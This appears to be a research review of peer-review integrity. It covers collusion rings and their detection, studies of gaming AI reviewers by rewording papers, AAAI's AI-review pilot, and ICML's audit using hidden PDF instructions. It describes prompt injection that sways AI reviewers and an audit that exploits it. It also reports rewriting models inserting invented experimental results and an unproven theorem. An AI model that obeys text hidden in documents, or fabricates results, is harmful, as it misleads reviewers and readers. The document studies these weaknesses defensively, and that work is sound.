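Xing and Brian's simulated conference has 6,000 papers, 9,000 reviewers and an acceptance rate of 25%. A two-person deal raised a member's chance of acceptance from 25.0% to 28.2%. The gain is small partly because a partner's bid to review the paper usually fails. When the partner does get the paper, the implied increase is 10 to 12 percentage points. The gain grew with ring size up to four members, where it reached 4.8 points, and then shrank as members competed for the same three reviewing slots.

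When 5% of reviewers colluded in the most effective way, they displaced 70 honest papers from the 1,500 accepted. The average quality of accepted papers hardly changed, because the displaced papers and their replacements were both close to the borderline. Collusion could therefore be a serious problem at a conference without showing in its overall statistics.

*CABAL* is a smaller simulation in which language models play the reviewers. It has 100 artificial papers and 140 reviewer profiles based on real researchers. Each collusion ring has two or three reviewers who work in similar fields and know which papers to promote. Each run with collusion has a matching run without it that uses the same papers, reviewers and assignment method, so any systematic difference should come from the collusion.

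In the honest runs, 28–30% of the target papers had at least one designated accomplice among their reviewers, because the accomplices were suitable reviewers. Collusion raised this share to 72–77%. The accomplices then scored these papers about two points higher on a ten-point scale than the honest reviewers did. A paper with an accomplice among its reviewers gained nearly 0.9 points on average.

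The jump in assignments partly reflects how much weight the simulation gives to bids. Each step up in a positive bid adds two points to a reviewer's matching score, while affinity adds less than one, so expertise can hardly ever outweigh a stronger bid. The two-point inflation also reflects how one language model interpreted its instructions, so it isn't evidence of what human colluders do. Xing and Brian also used two points, but they assumed that figure, so the agreement between the studies isn't independent confirmation.

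*CABAL* supports the finding that overall statistics reveal little about collusion. In its simulation, the same language model played the reviewers and, in a separate role, graded the papers. The reviewers' top 30 papers included 23.0 of the grader's top 30 when no one colluded, and 22.9 when half of the author-reviewers did. The average review score rose from 4.34 to 4.72, but a conference would struggle to distinguish that from a year of better papers or more generous reviewers.

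### Searching the bids for rings

If overall statistics don't reveal collusion, a conference can look for suspicious groups instead, starting with bids, since members of a ring bid on each other's papers unusually often. Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested whether this pattern is enough to find the rings in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*.

Jecmen and colleagues used two sets of bids. One came from the AAMAS 2021 conference on autonomous agents, with 526 papers and 596 reviewers. Its bids were real, but the researchers had to use declared conflicts of interest to guess who had written each paper. The other had 2,446 papers and 2,483 reviewers, with real authors and artificial bids. The researchers planted rings of different sizes in both sets and varied how many of each other's papers the members bid on. They then ran several algorithms that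 search networks for unusually dense groups, including some that other researchers had used to find fake reviews and fake followers on social media.

The algorithms could find some large rings whose members bid on most of each other's papers, especially in the AAMAS data, but they usually missed smaller rings. When ten colluders bid on all of each other's papers, the best algorithm's output overlapped with the true ring by only 31% on average. Overlap here is the number of people in both the output and the true ring, divided by the number in either. For a ring of ten, an algorithm that flags ten people, five of them correctly, scores 5/15, or 33%.

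In the AAMAS data, rings that avoided detection had up to 30% of their papers reviewed by accomplices, and 54% of their members had at least one paper reviewed by an accomplice. In the other dataset, the figures were 24% and 35%.

These results cover only algorithms that use bids and authorship. Conferences also have data on how well each reviewer's expertise fits each paper, and a bid far outside a reviewer's field is more suspicious than one within it. Jecmen and colleagues recommend using such information in future detectors. But they chose the members of their rings at random, whereas people who answer recruitment posts usually work in the same area, so their expertise offers an innocent explanation for every bid in the ring.

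### Experts who look like colluders

Suppose only ten people work on a narrow problem, and they all submit papers to the same conference. They will probably bid on each other's papers because those are the ones they understand and want to read. A collusion ring of ten strangers from that field would bid in much the same way.

Jecmen and colleagues found groups that bid heavily on each other's papers among reviewers they assumed to be honest. In the AAMAS data, some groups of five had made at least 80% of all possible bids on each other's papers. In the artificial data, some groups of four had made all of them. In Xing and Brian's simulation, 6.8% of honest reviewers had bid on a paper whose author had also bid on theirs. AAAI also acknowledges in its letter that pairs of authors can end up reviewing each other's papers without colluding.

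*CABAL* has a collusive and an honest version of the same conference, so we can check whether an algorithm flags people for colluding or for having similar interests. With 47 colluders among the 140 reviewers, one algorithm flagged 20 people, 12 of whom were colluders. In the honest version, where nobody colluded, the same algorithm flagged 14 of those 47 people, because it had detected a research community that the rings happened to come from.

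Another algorithm caught 16 of 18 colluders, but only by flagging 89 of the 140 reviewers. Looking only at the strongest bids helped. One algorithm then flagged about four people on average, three of them colluders, but missed the other 15. Searching for a single suspicious group doesn't suit a conference with many small rings, because finding one ring leaves the rest undetected. These detection results come from one set of simulated bids, so the exact numbers could easily change with another.

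Xing and Brian tested simpler warning signs, such as unusual bids or people bidding on each other's papers. In the best result, 53% of the people flagged were colluders (precision), and 23% of all colluders were flagged (recall). Different tactics defeated different tests, but a tactic that hid a ring from one test sometimes made it easier to detect with another. Combining several signs should therefore work better than using one, though neither study tested a combined detector.

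### Removing a group's reviews

Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, look for the effects of collusion on scores rather than its traces in reviewers' bids on papers. The method is based on Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auctions, in which the organizer calculates the result with and without each bidder and charges bidders for the difference they make to everyone else. The detector similarly deletes all reviews by a suspected group and recalculates the results.

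The detector then measures how many of the group's papers lose their places and how much the average scores of other people's papers rise. It also measures how much the reviewers of the group's papers disagreed, since a mix of inflated and honest scores should vary more than honest scores alone. For each measure, it compares the group with 200 random groups of the same size and raises an alarm if fewer than about 1% of random groups would look as extreme.

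This works for a group that the organizers already suspect, but they can't test every possible group in a pool of thousands. The full system therefore starts with clusters of reviewers who have similar research interests and institutions. It then adds or removes one person at a time, keeping each change that makes the group look more suspicious. Each of the three measures produces its own group this way. The organizers can then look at everyone in any of these groups, or only at those in at least two.

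Rabinovitz and colleagues planted rings of up to 150 people in data from ICLR 2021, which had a pool of 6,385 reviewers. A broad list, which included everyone from any group, had a recall of about 80% and a precision of about 55%. A strict list had a precision of over 90% for larger rings but a recall of about 20%.

The broad list does much worse with small rings, because it still has around 150 names. If it catches 80% of a ring of 30, it contains 24 colluders and about 126 innocent people. The strict list includes fewer innocent people, but it passed the statistical test consistently only when the ring had about 120 members. The pairs and small groups that form through public posts are far too small for either list to be much use.

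The test also favored the detector in some ways. Members of the planted rings gave each other top scores and marked down everyone else's papers, though people who only trade favors don't need to mark anyone down. Rabinovitz and colleagues report similar patterns for subtler rings, but with weaker statistical evidence. They also built each ring from people with similar profiles, using the same kind of clusters that the detector searches, so a ring whose members had less in common would be harder to find.

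The low rate of false alarms is harder to trust than the detection rate. ICLR keeps reviewers' identities secret, so Rabinovitz and colleagues had to match reviews to people at random, which removed any tendency of real colleagues to like the same papers. Suppose 30 researchers all favor a method that most of their field dislikes. They might honestly give each other's papers high scores and rival papers low ones, so removing their reviews would change the results just as removing a ring's reviews would. Comparing them with random groups would then wrongly suggest collusion, and the test data couldn't show how often this happens.

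### False alarms when nobody knows how many people collude

All of these detection studies planted their own colluders because no conference publishes bids that identify real ones. Their detection rates therefore apply to rings that behave as the researchers imagined. A simulation can show that a detector fails against a plausible ring, which is a good reason not to rely on that detector, but it can't show that a successful detector would also find real rings, whose members may be more careful or much clumsier. Matching a simulation's numbers of papers and reviewers to a real conference doesn't fix this, because the public data doesn't show how much colluders value an acceptance or how long their partnerships last.

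We also can't learn from simulations how many reviewers collude, and without that number a conference can't know how many of the people it flags are guilty. In Xing and Brian's simulation, about 450 of the 9,000 reviewers colluded. The best test's precision and recall imply that it caught about 104 of them and wrongly flagged about 93 honest reviewers. If only 90 reviewers had colluded and the test's recall and false positive rate had stayed the same, it would have caught about 21 and wrongly flagged about 97, so more than four in five of the people it flagged would have been innocent.

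Those people could face severe consequences. *CABAL* reports that AAAI threatened confirmed violators with rejection of their papers or bans lasting several years. Even an accusation that the conference later drops can damage a career, particularly that of a junior researcher in a small field. Jecmen and colleagues therefore say that organizers should investigate thoroughly by hand before they act against anyone. Investigators could check whether suspicious bids led to assignments, and whether those reviewers then gave far higher scores than the other reviewers did. A friendly expert might also bid and score this way, so these checks can't prove an agreement, but messages between the partners could.

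A conference can act on weaker evidence if the response does little harm to innocent people. It could keep flagged reviewers from getting each other's papers without accusing anyone or telling others about the suspicion. A wrongly flagged reviewer would lose only the chance to review a few papers. In a large field, those papers would go to someone almost as well qualified, but in a field with ten experts, they could go to reviewers who don't understand them.

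## Controlled experiments on how easily AI reviewers are swayed

Unlike collusion, rewording a paper to please an AI reviewer doesn't require a partner. To measure how much an author gains from it, researchers can give the same model the original and reworded versions and compare the scores. In the experiments so far, cheap automated rewriting has raised scores on a ten-point scale by roughly half a point on average, and by more than a point for some papers.

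### Rewriting a whole paper

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had an AI reviewer score 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. A language model then rewrote each paper in response to its review, without new experiments or human checks, and the AI reviewer scored the new version. They tested all 24 combinations of four sets of instructions, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewing models (the same two and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Each rewrite cost about 25 cents. Scores rose by 0.45 points on average, and the rise was statistically significant in nearly every combination.

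Researchers had shown by 2024 that instructions hidden in a paper can sway AI reviewers, but most conferences forbid such instructions and reject papers found to contain them. Baumann and colleagues point out that authors can use a model to rewrite their papers without breaking any current rule.

The models did more than reword the papers. Baumann and colleagues compared the original and revised versions of five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most changes were stylistic, but the models had added an experiment with invented results to one paper and a theorem without a proof to another. Some of the 0.45-point increase may therefore come from fabrication.

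### Changing only the abstract

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, avoided most of this problem by changing only the abstract, which made up about 3.5% of a typical conference paper. They used 100 papers:

- 40 human-written papers that ICLR had rejected in 2025
- 40 AI-written papers rejected by Agents4Science, a conference for AI-generated research
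- 20 papers published in the journal *Nature Communications*

The main results cover the 80 rejected papers, with GPT 5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash as reviewers. Because a model's scores vary from run to run, Li and colleagues collected eight reviews of each paper before the change and eight after. They counted the change as a success if the average score rose and a statistical test gave less than a 5% probability that chance alone would produce so clear a rise.

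They tried three kinds of rewording, and for about 38% of papers the best of the three succeeded. With three chances per paper, luck alone could produce successes for up to about 14%, so most of the effect is real. By a looser measure, the average score rose at all for over 60% of papers, but this is weak evidence because at least one of three new averages would beat the original up to 75% of the time even if rewording had no effect.

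In the successful cases, scores rose by an average of 1.31 points with Gemini and 0.88 with GPT. If the other papers' scores stayed the same, the average increase over all papers would be about 0.5 points with Gemini and 0.3 with GPT, similar to what Baumann and colleagues found.

Rewording worked best on papers that the AI reviewer had initially scored below 4. It succeeded for more than half of these, compared with less than 30% of those scored between 4 and 7. Regression to the mean may explain part of this difference, since a paper with an unluckily low first score will tend to score higher the second time even without rewording. The result is still worrying for any journal that wants to use AI to screen out its weakest submissions.

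The effect was smaller for the journal papers, where the abstract made up only about 1.5% of the text. The most effective kind of rewording succeeded for four of the 20 papers with Gemini and one with GPT. Chance alone would produce one success in 20.

A new abstract raised the ratings for soundness and contribution more than the rating for presentation, although the experiments hadn't changed. According to Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory, changing the weights on the review form doesn't help in this situation. Two of the three kinds of rewording also made the eight reviews agree more closely, so a conference can't treat agreement between repeated reviews as a sign that nobody has influenced them.

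Li and colleagues spent about a dollar and five minutes on each paper. They spent about 17 times as much on one paper whose score had been hard to raise. Its score had already risen by half a point, and it rose by about another point. One paper is weak evidence, but authors with more money may well be able to raise their scores more.

Authors who already use AI to polish their papers might gain less from rewording. Li and colleagues found that two of the three kinds of rewording succeeded more often on human-written papers than on AI-written ones, perhaps because the AI-written papers were already close to what the reviewer rated highly. Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) argue in *Review Arcade* that we have to assume authors polish their papers with AI before submitting.

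### Did the papers' merit stay the same?

These gains violate the invariance condition only if the two versions of a paper have equal merit, and none of these experiments asked human experts whether they did. Li and colleagues define merit as the judgment expert reviewers would reach, then assume that rewording the abstract doesn't affect it. This seems right for the quality of a paper's experiments. But one kind of rewording deliberately exaggerated the paper's contribution, and a careful human might have marked the paper down for that. The AI reviewer's error would then be larger than the measured gain.

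The new abstracts may also have explained some papers better, which a conference might want to reward. Li and colleagues found that the new abstracts were no more fluent than the originals, but they measured fluency only by how well an old language model, GPT-2 XL, could predict the text. A better test would have experts compare the two versions without knowing which was the original.

An AI reviewer's assessment should also change when a paper's merit changes. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four current models review 200 articles published in leading journals, then planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each. The models detected between 17% and 60.5% of the flaws. A reviewer like this could rate a paper as more sound because of its abstract while missing an error in its methods.

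### Rewrites that work on several models

An author may not know which model a conference uses or what instructions the model gets. Li and colleagues therefore tested their new abstracts on larger models from the same company, on models from another company, and with review instructions that ranged from none to elaborate. Success rates generally fell, but the successful abstracts raised scores by about as much as before. An author can therefore benefit from practicing on a model other than the one the conference uses, though less often than from practicing on the same model.

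A possible reason is that AI reviewers look for similar things. Baumann and colleagues studied this using 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, of which detection software had labeled 21% as fully AI-generated. To check the labels, they looked at 58 reviews that authors had accused of being AI-generated, and the software had flagged 50 of them. They converted the reviews into embeddings and measured how similar reviews of *different* papers were. The average similarity was 0.486 for AI reviews and 0.467 for the rest, a small difference that appeared in all 21 subject areas.

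The difference was larger when they generated their own reviews of the 60 papers:

| Average similarity | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of the same paper | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| Same paper, weaknesses and questions only | 0.658 | 0.835 |
| Reviews of different papers | 0.470 | 0.553 (Claude), 0.646 (GPT-5.1) |

The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of more than a fifth of the papers. Some of the similarity among the AI reviews comes from giving every model the same instructions and format, and embeddings measure similar language as well as similar opinions. But the gap between human and AI reviews of the same paper widened when the comparison covered only weaknesses and questions, so standard summaries don't fully explain the gap.

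### The case against automating reviews

Baumann and colleagues conclude that today's AI systems should not produce paper reviews. They argue that any such system must preserve the diversity of expert opinion and resist manipulation, and that current systems do neither. Even if a system did both, the research community would still have to decide who is accountable for mistakes and how much human oversight it wants.

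Baumann and colleagues answer four objections, one of which is that human reviewers are inconsistent and biased too. At NeurIPS, about half of the accepted papers would have received a different decision from other reviewers. Baumann and colleagues reply that different people make different errors, which partly cancel out, while models share theirs, and that a trick that works on one human reviewer doesn't work on all the others. The point about shared errors fits the low effective number of scores in panels of models, but a small human panel doesn't cancel much error either. Human scores at ICLR 2026 had a correlation of only 0.18, so the average scores of two panels of four would have a correlation of about 0.47.

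Another objection is that rewriting improves papers. Baumann and colleagues reply that these rewrites added no new science and sometimes added false claims. Their reply is convincing for the invented results, but they didn't test whether readers found the other changes helpful.

A third objection is that better models will solve the problem. Baumann and colleagues answer that future improvement doesn't justify using a system that fails now. King and Worthington found AI reviews better than those of well-paid experts, so they might say that the improvement has already happened. But an AI reviewer can write excellent reviews of ordinary papers and still be easy to manipulate.

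The last objection is that nobody can enforce a ban on AI reviews. Baumann and colleagues say they are not proposing to ban all AI assistance. They want conferences to test AI systems for manipulation and accuracy before letting them influence acceptance, and to publish the models and instructions they use. Publishing these details would help outsiders find weaknesses, but it would also help authors tune their papers to the system.

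The paper's evidence on the accuracy of AI scores is weaker than it appears. AI scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with human scores, but human scores on the same papers had a correlation of only 0.14 with each other. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.62 between a GPT model's scores and the average human score at ICLR 2026. This is higher partly because averages are less noisy than single scores.

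Human scores predicted ICLR's decisions better than AI scores did. An accepted paper had a higher average human score than a rejected one about 82% of the time, compared with 71% for AI scores. Among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the figures were 80% and 75%. But the area chairs who made those decisions could read the reviews and may have discounted the ones that looked AI-generated, so the comparison doesn't show which reviews were right.

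### Luck and manipulation

An AI reviewer can give the same paper different scores because a language model's output is partly random. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes a study of nearly 14,000 AI reviews of 200 ICLR papers, published in October 2026 by Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland. Each model reviewed each paper ten times under identical conditions. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of papers, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for just over 30%. The title of Voss's article is misleading, because 56.5% is the share of papers whose scores did *not* vary. Depending on the model, all ten scores were within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers.

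Random variation spreads a paper's scores around an average, while successful manipulation moves the average itself. Suppose Ana's paper needs a 6, and an AI reviewer gives it a 6 in 20% of runs and a lower score in the rest. Rewording raises the 20% to 60%. Her chances of getting a 6 are:

| | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| One AI score | 20% | 60% |
| Median of five AI scores | 6% | 68% |

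Taking the median of five runs makes a submission much less likely to pass by chance, but it makes manipulation slightly more reliable, because a manipulated submission is also less likely to fail by chance.

Randomness in AI scores helps authors who can get several official scores. If Ana submits the original paper to three conferences in turn, and each uses one AI score, she has a 49% chance of getting a 6 at least once. If each uses the median of five AI scores, her chance is 16%. Persistence also helps under human review, but each attempt takes months. A journal or benchmark that offered instant AI scores and unlimited resubmission would remove most of that delay. It could prevent authors from exploiting this by limiting the number of attempts and keeping the old score if the work hasn't changed much.

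If Ana instead tests a draft privately, a lucky 6 won't carry over to the official review. Only a higher average score will, and she may need several test reviews of each draft to detect one. A more repeatable model is therefore fairer to people who submit once, but it also makes it easier to tune a paper to that model.

Repeatable scores can also be uninformative. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested an older model, GPT-4o-mini, whose repeated scores for the same paper typically varied by only about 0.2 points. The scores' statistical reliability was still poor, at 0.42 out of 1, which suggests the model gave most papers nearly the same score. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI research agents, GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade four times in a row to 86.5% of submissions, compared with 57.7% for Claude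 Opus 5.5. On one of the stricter pass decisions, GPT-6 Astra was perfectly consistent because it failed every submission.

### Newer models and new versions

Neither of the main rewriting experiments used the strongest current models as reviewers. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models than those experiments did, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 504 ICLR 2026 papers. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in a more confident tone, a more cautious tone, and styles typical of native and non-native English writers. Automated checks suggested that the content stayed largely the same.

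The reviewers consistently preferred the confident versions. But the cautious versions contained 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. So the experiment may mostly show that models penalize very heavy hedging, not that an ordinary paper gains much by sounding bolder. Differences between native and non-native styles mattered much less and varied by model.

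*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) covers twenty recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but is mainly about differences between versions. On a sample of ICLR 2027 submissions, Claude Opus 4.6 rated 82% of papers on the accept side of the scale, while Opus 5.5, released seven months later, rated only 12% there. Rerunning either version moved only one paper to the other side. If a new version can change verdicts this much, it might also be easier or harder for authors to sway, so a conference would need to repeat its manipulation tests for every version.

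A harsh model may still be easy to sway. GPT-6.1 Sol gave 23 of 24 papers a 2 on a four-point scale, so a small gain from rewording might not show up in its ratings. But those ratings would be of little use to a conference. Guo found that percentiles were more informative, and rewording might well change those.

### From the AI review to the human decision

Li and colleagues warn that inflated AI reviews could lead editors to accept papers they would otherwise reject. This is plausible, but their paper doesn't describe any experiment with editors. A conference could test it by randomly assigning area chairs to see an AI review of either the original or the reworded paper, then comparing their recommendations.

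Hiding the AI scores from area chairs might not help much, because the comments in a review also convey a verdict and could still influence them. Guo removed the scores and recommendations from reviews by the two versions of Claude Opus and had GPT-6.1 Sol rate the papers from the remaining text. It put 35–38% of them on the accept side based on the older version's comments, but only 1% based on the newer version's. In an example from Li and colleagues, a reworded abstract led to more praise and fewer criticisms as well as a higher score.

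### Defenses

Neither Baumann and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested any defenses. The other evidence suggests that better instructions won't be enough. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that changing the review instructions didn't alter the direction or statistical significance of any effect. Even when Guo told models that about 30% of submissions are accepted, the two versions of Claude Opus differed by 79 percentage points in the share of papers they rated on the accept side. No one has tested whether rewriting every submission in a standard style before review protects against these manipulations.

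Giving AI scores a small fixed weight, as discussed earlier, is more dependable because it works however the model responds to wording. At a weight of 20%, the average gain of 0.45 points adds only 0.09 to a paper's total, and a gain of 1.31 adds 0.26. This protection disappears if a conference uses AI to reject papers before any human reads them, because the AI score then has all the weight.

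## Field trials and deployments at large conferences

In 2026, AAAI added one clearly labeled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. King and Worthington call this the largest deployment to date. The AI reviewer produced no scores, a stricter limit than giving AI scores a small weight.

### How AAAI's system worked

Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe the system, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5:

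1. Software converted each paper into a format that preserved its equations and tables, because the model often misread them in the original PDF.
2. The model examined the paper in five stages: its story (the problem and the claimed contribution), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for related published work.
3. The model drafted a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims and wrote a final version.
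4. A second model looked for problems such as offensive language, bias or details that revealed the authors' identities, and people inspected the reviews it flagged.

The organizers also inspected the output for the first 30% of papers before processing the rest. OpenAI covered the cost of the reviews, which was less than $1 per paper. Invented references were very rare. A check of 100 reviews containing 1,356 references found one error, a real paper listed under the wrong venue.

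AAAI then surveyed authors, reviewers and the senior researchers who oversee reviewing. It received 5,834 responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors and 0.48 points higher for thoroughness. They rated AI reviews worse for overemphasizing minor issues (by 0.38 points) and making technical errors (by 0.22).

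These comparisons may make the AI reviews look better than they are, because answering was voluntary and respondents knew which reviews came from a model. Authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than reviewers did, perhaps partly because a human review came with a rating that could lead to rejection. But the labels don't fully explain the preference. King and Worthington cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, in which two editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-written rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

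Biswas and colleagues also tested whether the system could catch planted flaws. They had a model make 783 altered versions of AAAI 2025 papers, each with one new flaw. Another model then judged whether each review had caught the flaw.

| Flaw planted in | Caught with a single prompt | Caught by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
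| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The full system did clearly better than a single prompt, but the benchmark doesn't penalize false complaints, so a reviewer could raise its score by complaining about everything. The system was weakest on significance, and poor judgment of novelty and impact was also the most common criticism in the survey's written comments. This weakness also makes the system easier to manipulate, because significance is probably the easiest quality for authors to exaggerate through wording.

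### Reviews without scores

In its *Overview of the AI Review System*, AAAI promised authors that the AI review would contain no scores, ratings or recommendations, and that humans would make every decision. An author who sways the AI reviewer therefore gains only if its review persuades a person. AAAI also kept its prompts secret and didn't let authors try the system before submitting, so they couldn't revise their papers to raise an official score.

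These measures reduce the incentive to write for the model but may not remove it. In the survey, 13.8% of reviewers and chairs said that an AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of a paper, while 55.6% said it hadn't. Suppose rewording makes the AI review more favorable for 38% of papers, the success rate in Li and colleagues' experiment on abstracts. Suppose a more favorable review then changes a reader's opinion 14% of the time, and a third of those changes affect the decision. Rewording would raise a paper's chance of acceptance by about 1.8 percentage points. In the earlier deterrence example, acceptance was worth 100 times the effort of rewording, so rewording was worthwhile whenever it raised that chance by more than one point. The one-third figure is a guess, but the example shows that even a small influence on decisions can make rewording worthwhile when it takes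 almost no effort.

AAAI also used AI text at two points where it could strongly affect decisions. Chairs could read the AI review when deciding which papers to reject after the first phase, before authors could reply. In the second phase, a model summarized the reviews and discussion for senior committee members. A summary has no score either, but it can make one side of an argument sound stronger.

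### What the pilot didn't measure

The pilot didn't measure strategic behavior. The survey covered whether the reviews were useful, and the benchmark tested whether the system detected flaws that nobody had tried to hide. Some respondents worried that authors would start writing for AI reviewers, but we don't know how many did or whether it worked. AAAI says it tested the system against known adversarial attacks and had safeguards to detect them. Such safeguards can catch hidden instructions but are unlikely to catch an abstract that just sounds more impressive.

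The pilot also had no comparison group, because every paper in full review received an AI review. If AAAI had given AI reviews to a random half of the papers, it could have measured how the reviews affected decisions. To find out whether authors write differently for a model, a conference would have to tell them about the AI reviews before they write. It could, for instance, announce AI reviews in only some subject areas, chosen at random.

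A cheaper test would be to reword 1,000 papers after the decisions and run them through the same system. At AAAI's prices, the new reviews would cost less than $1,000. Experts could then judge which of each paper's two reviews was more favorable, without knowing which review was of the reworded version.

### Two policies at ICML

ICML 2026 had no official AI reviewer, but it ran a randomized trial of two policies on human reviewers' use of language models. One policy banned it completely. The permissive policy let reviewers use the models to understand papers and polish their own writing, but not to judge a paper or draft a review.

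Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, explain that ICML chose two policies, a ban and a permissive one, because its reviewers were divided. Of the 74 past reviewers who responded to a survey, about 40% strongly preferred the ban and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive policy. About half said they would insist on a ban as authors. The ban proved less popular when ICML asked everyone. According to Kim and colleagues, authors required it for 29.4% of main-track papers, and only 16.2% of reviewers preferred it.

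Kim and colleagues randomized both papers and reviewers:

- **Papers.** Of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted the permissive policy, ICML moved a random 10% to the ban. Only reviewers working under the ban could review those papers, while the other papers could get reviewers of either kind.
- **Reviewers.** Among reviewers who were willing to follow either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed the permissive one, ICML put 1,008 under the ban and 912 under the permissive policy. The analysis compared their reviews on 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group.

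The policies made almost no difference to acceptance rates or scores. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers moved to the ban and 26.5% of the others, with average scores of 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews were about 7% longer under the permissive policy. In the comparison of papers, area chairs rated the permissive-policy reviews very slightly higher, which may partly reflect their length. The comparison of reviewers showed no difference in quality.

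*Beyond Final Decisions* (Yuan, Zhang et al., 2026) cites earlier observational research in which AI-assisted reviews tended to give higher scores. Reviewers who choose to use AI may be more generous anyway, so the ICML trial is better evidence about the effect of a policy. But the trial doesn't show that using AI has no effect on scores, because many reviewers ignored the ban and some who were allowed to use a model didn't use one.

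The average score differed by 0.002 points between the two groups of reviewers, with a margin of error of about 0.07. Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, classified 48.2% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% under the permissive policy. If the policy affected scores only by changing how those extra 13% of reviews were written, their scores could have shifted by about half a point without the trial detecting it. The groups differed much more in whether they used a model at all. In a survey after the review process, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy reported using one, compared with 22.5% under the ban. If the policy affected scores only through this difference in use, the trial rules out an average effect of using a model of more than about 0.1 points.

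The trial also provides little evidence about manipulation. ICML drew the groups after authors had accepted the permissive policy, so authors in both groups had written their papers with the same expectations. If 5% of them had tailored their papers to language models and gained half a point under the permissive policy, the average score would have risen by 0.025 points, too little for the trial to detect.

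### Unofficial AI judgments

The same survey suggests that models influenced some judgments at ICML even without an official AI reviewer. Among 425 reviewers who said they had worked under the permissive policy, 36.5% reported at least one use of a model that the policy explicitly prohibited. These uses included brainstorming feedback or questions (24.2%), drafting an outline or parts of the review (16.2%) and identifying a paper's strengths or weaknesses (14.8%). The policy didn't address using a model to check technical correctness, which 40.7% reported doing. Reviewers often blamed their workload or said they were unsure what the policy allowed. One admitted to sometimes being "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment".

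Of 160 area chairs who answered, 75 had used a model for their area chair work. Nearly half of those who described their use had the model combine the views of different reviewers.

A submitter who wants to sway these unofficial judgments doesn't know which model a reviewer will use or what the reviewer will ask it. But she can make a good guess about the model, since ChatGPT accounted for 53% of the tools that reviewers named. The conference is in a worse position than AAAI was, because it can't test the prompts, limit the weight of the answers or tell which reviews they affected.

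### An audit using hidden marks

ICML also checked whether reviewers obeyed the ban. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, explains that the organizers hid an instruction in each paper's PDF for any language model reading it to include two particular phrases in the review. Software drew the phrases for each paper at random from a list of 170,000, then searched the reviews for them. A person checked every match, in case a reviewer had noticed the instruction and was mentioning it.

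The audit flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a model. Of them, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, authors nominated to review as a condition of submitting a paper. ICML rejected the 497 papers for which they had been nominated. It also deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of their reviews.

The organizers put the chance that the audit wrongly flagged even one review at 1 in 10,000, so ICML could impose a severe penalty with little risk of punishing a reviewer who had obeyed the rule. By comparison, a detector that judges writing style would wrongly flag about 530 of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban if its false positive rate were just 1% and every reviewer had complied.

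The audit relied on the same weakness that prompt injection exploits. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. This helped ICML catch reviewers, but an author's hidden instructions might have worked on the same models. As developers make models better at ignoring such instructions, they will become less useful to both authors and organizers. Several survey respondents already called the audit's method obsolete.

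### How much the audit missed

The audit flagged about 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban and fewer than 5% of the reviewers, while 22.5% of respondents to the anonymous survey admitted using a model. The survey excluded people the audit had caught, so an estimate of all violators has to include them separately. About 63% of the 17,310 main-track reviewers, or 10,900 people, worked under the ban. If 22.5% of those the audit didn't catch used a model, there were about 2,800 violators in total, and the audit caught 18% of them.

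This estimate is rough because only 1,311 reviewers answered the survey. ICML had given its top award to 41% of those who told the survey about awards, compared with 25% of all reviewers. Adjusting for this hardly changes the result, which becomes 23.3%, but people who answer surveys may differ in other ways, and some may not have admitted breaking a rule. This table shows how the estimate changes if the true rate was half or double the reported one:

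| Model use among reviewers not caught | Total violators | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1,700 | 30% |
| 22.5% | 2,800 | 18% |
| 45% | 5,200 | 10% |

The audit therefore probably missed 70% to 90% of violators. Pangram's results suggest it missed even more, since the detector labeled roughly half of the reviews under the ban as AI-generated or mixed. But such detectors often label human reviews this way when a model has only polished them.

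Some of these misses are unsurprising, because the audit mainly catches reviewers who give a model the whole PDF and copy its answer, while the survey also counts people who asked a model to explain an unfamiliar concept. Some of the people the audit missed may therefore have broken the rule in less serious ways. Others may have been more careful, since the method was public for almost all of the review period.

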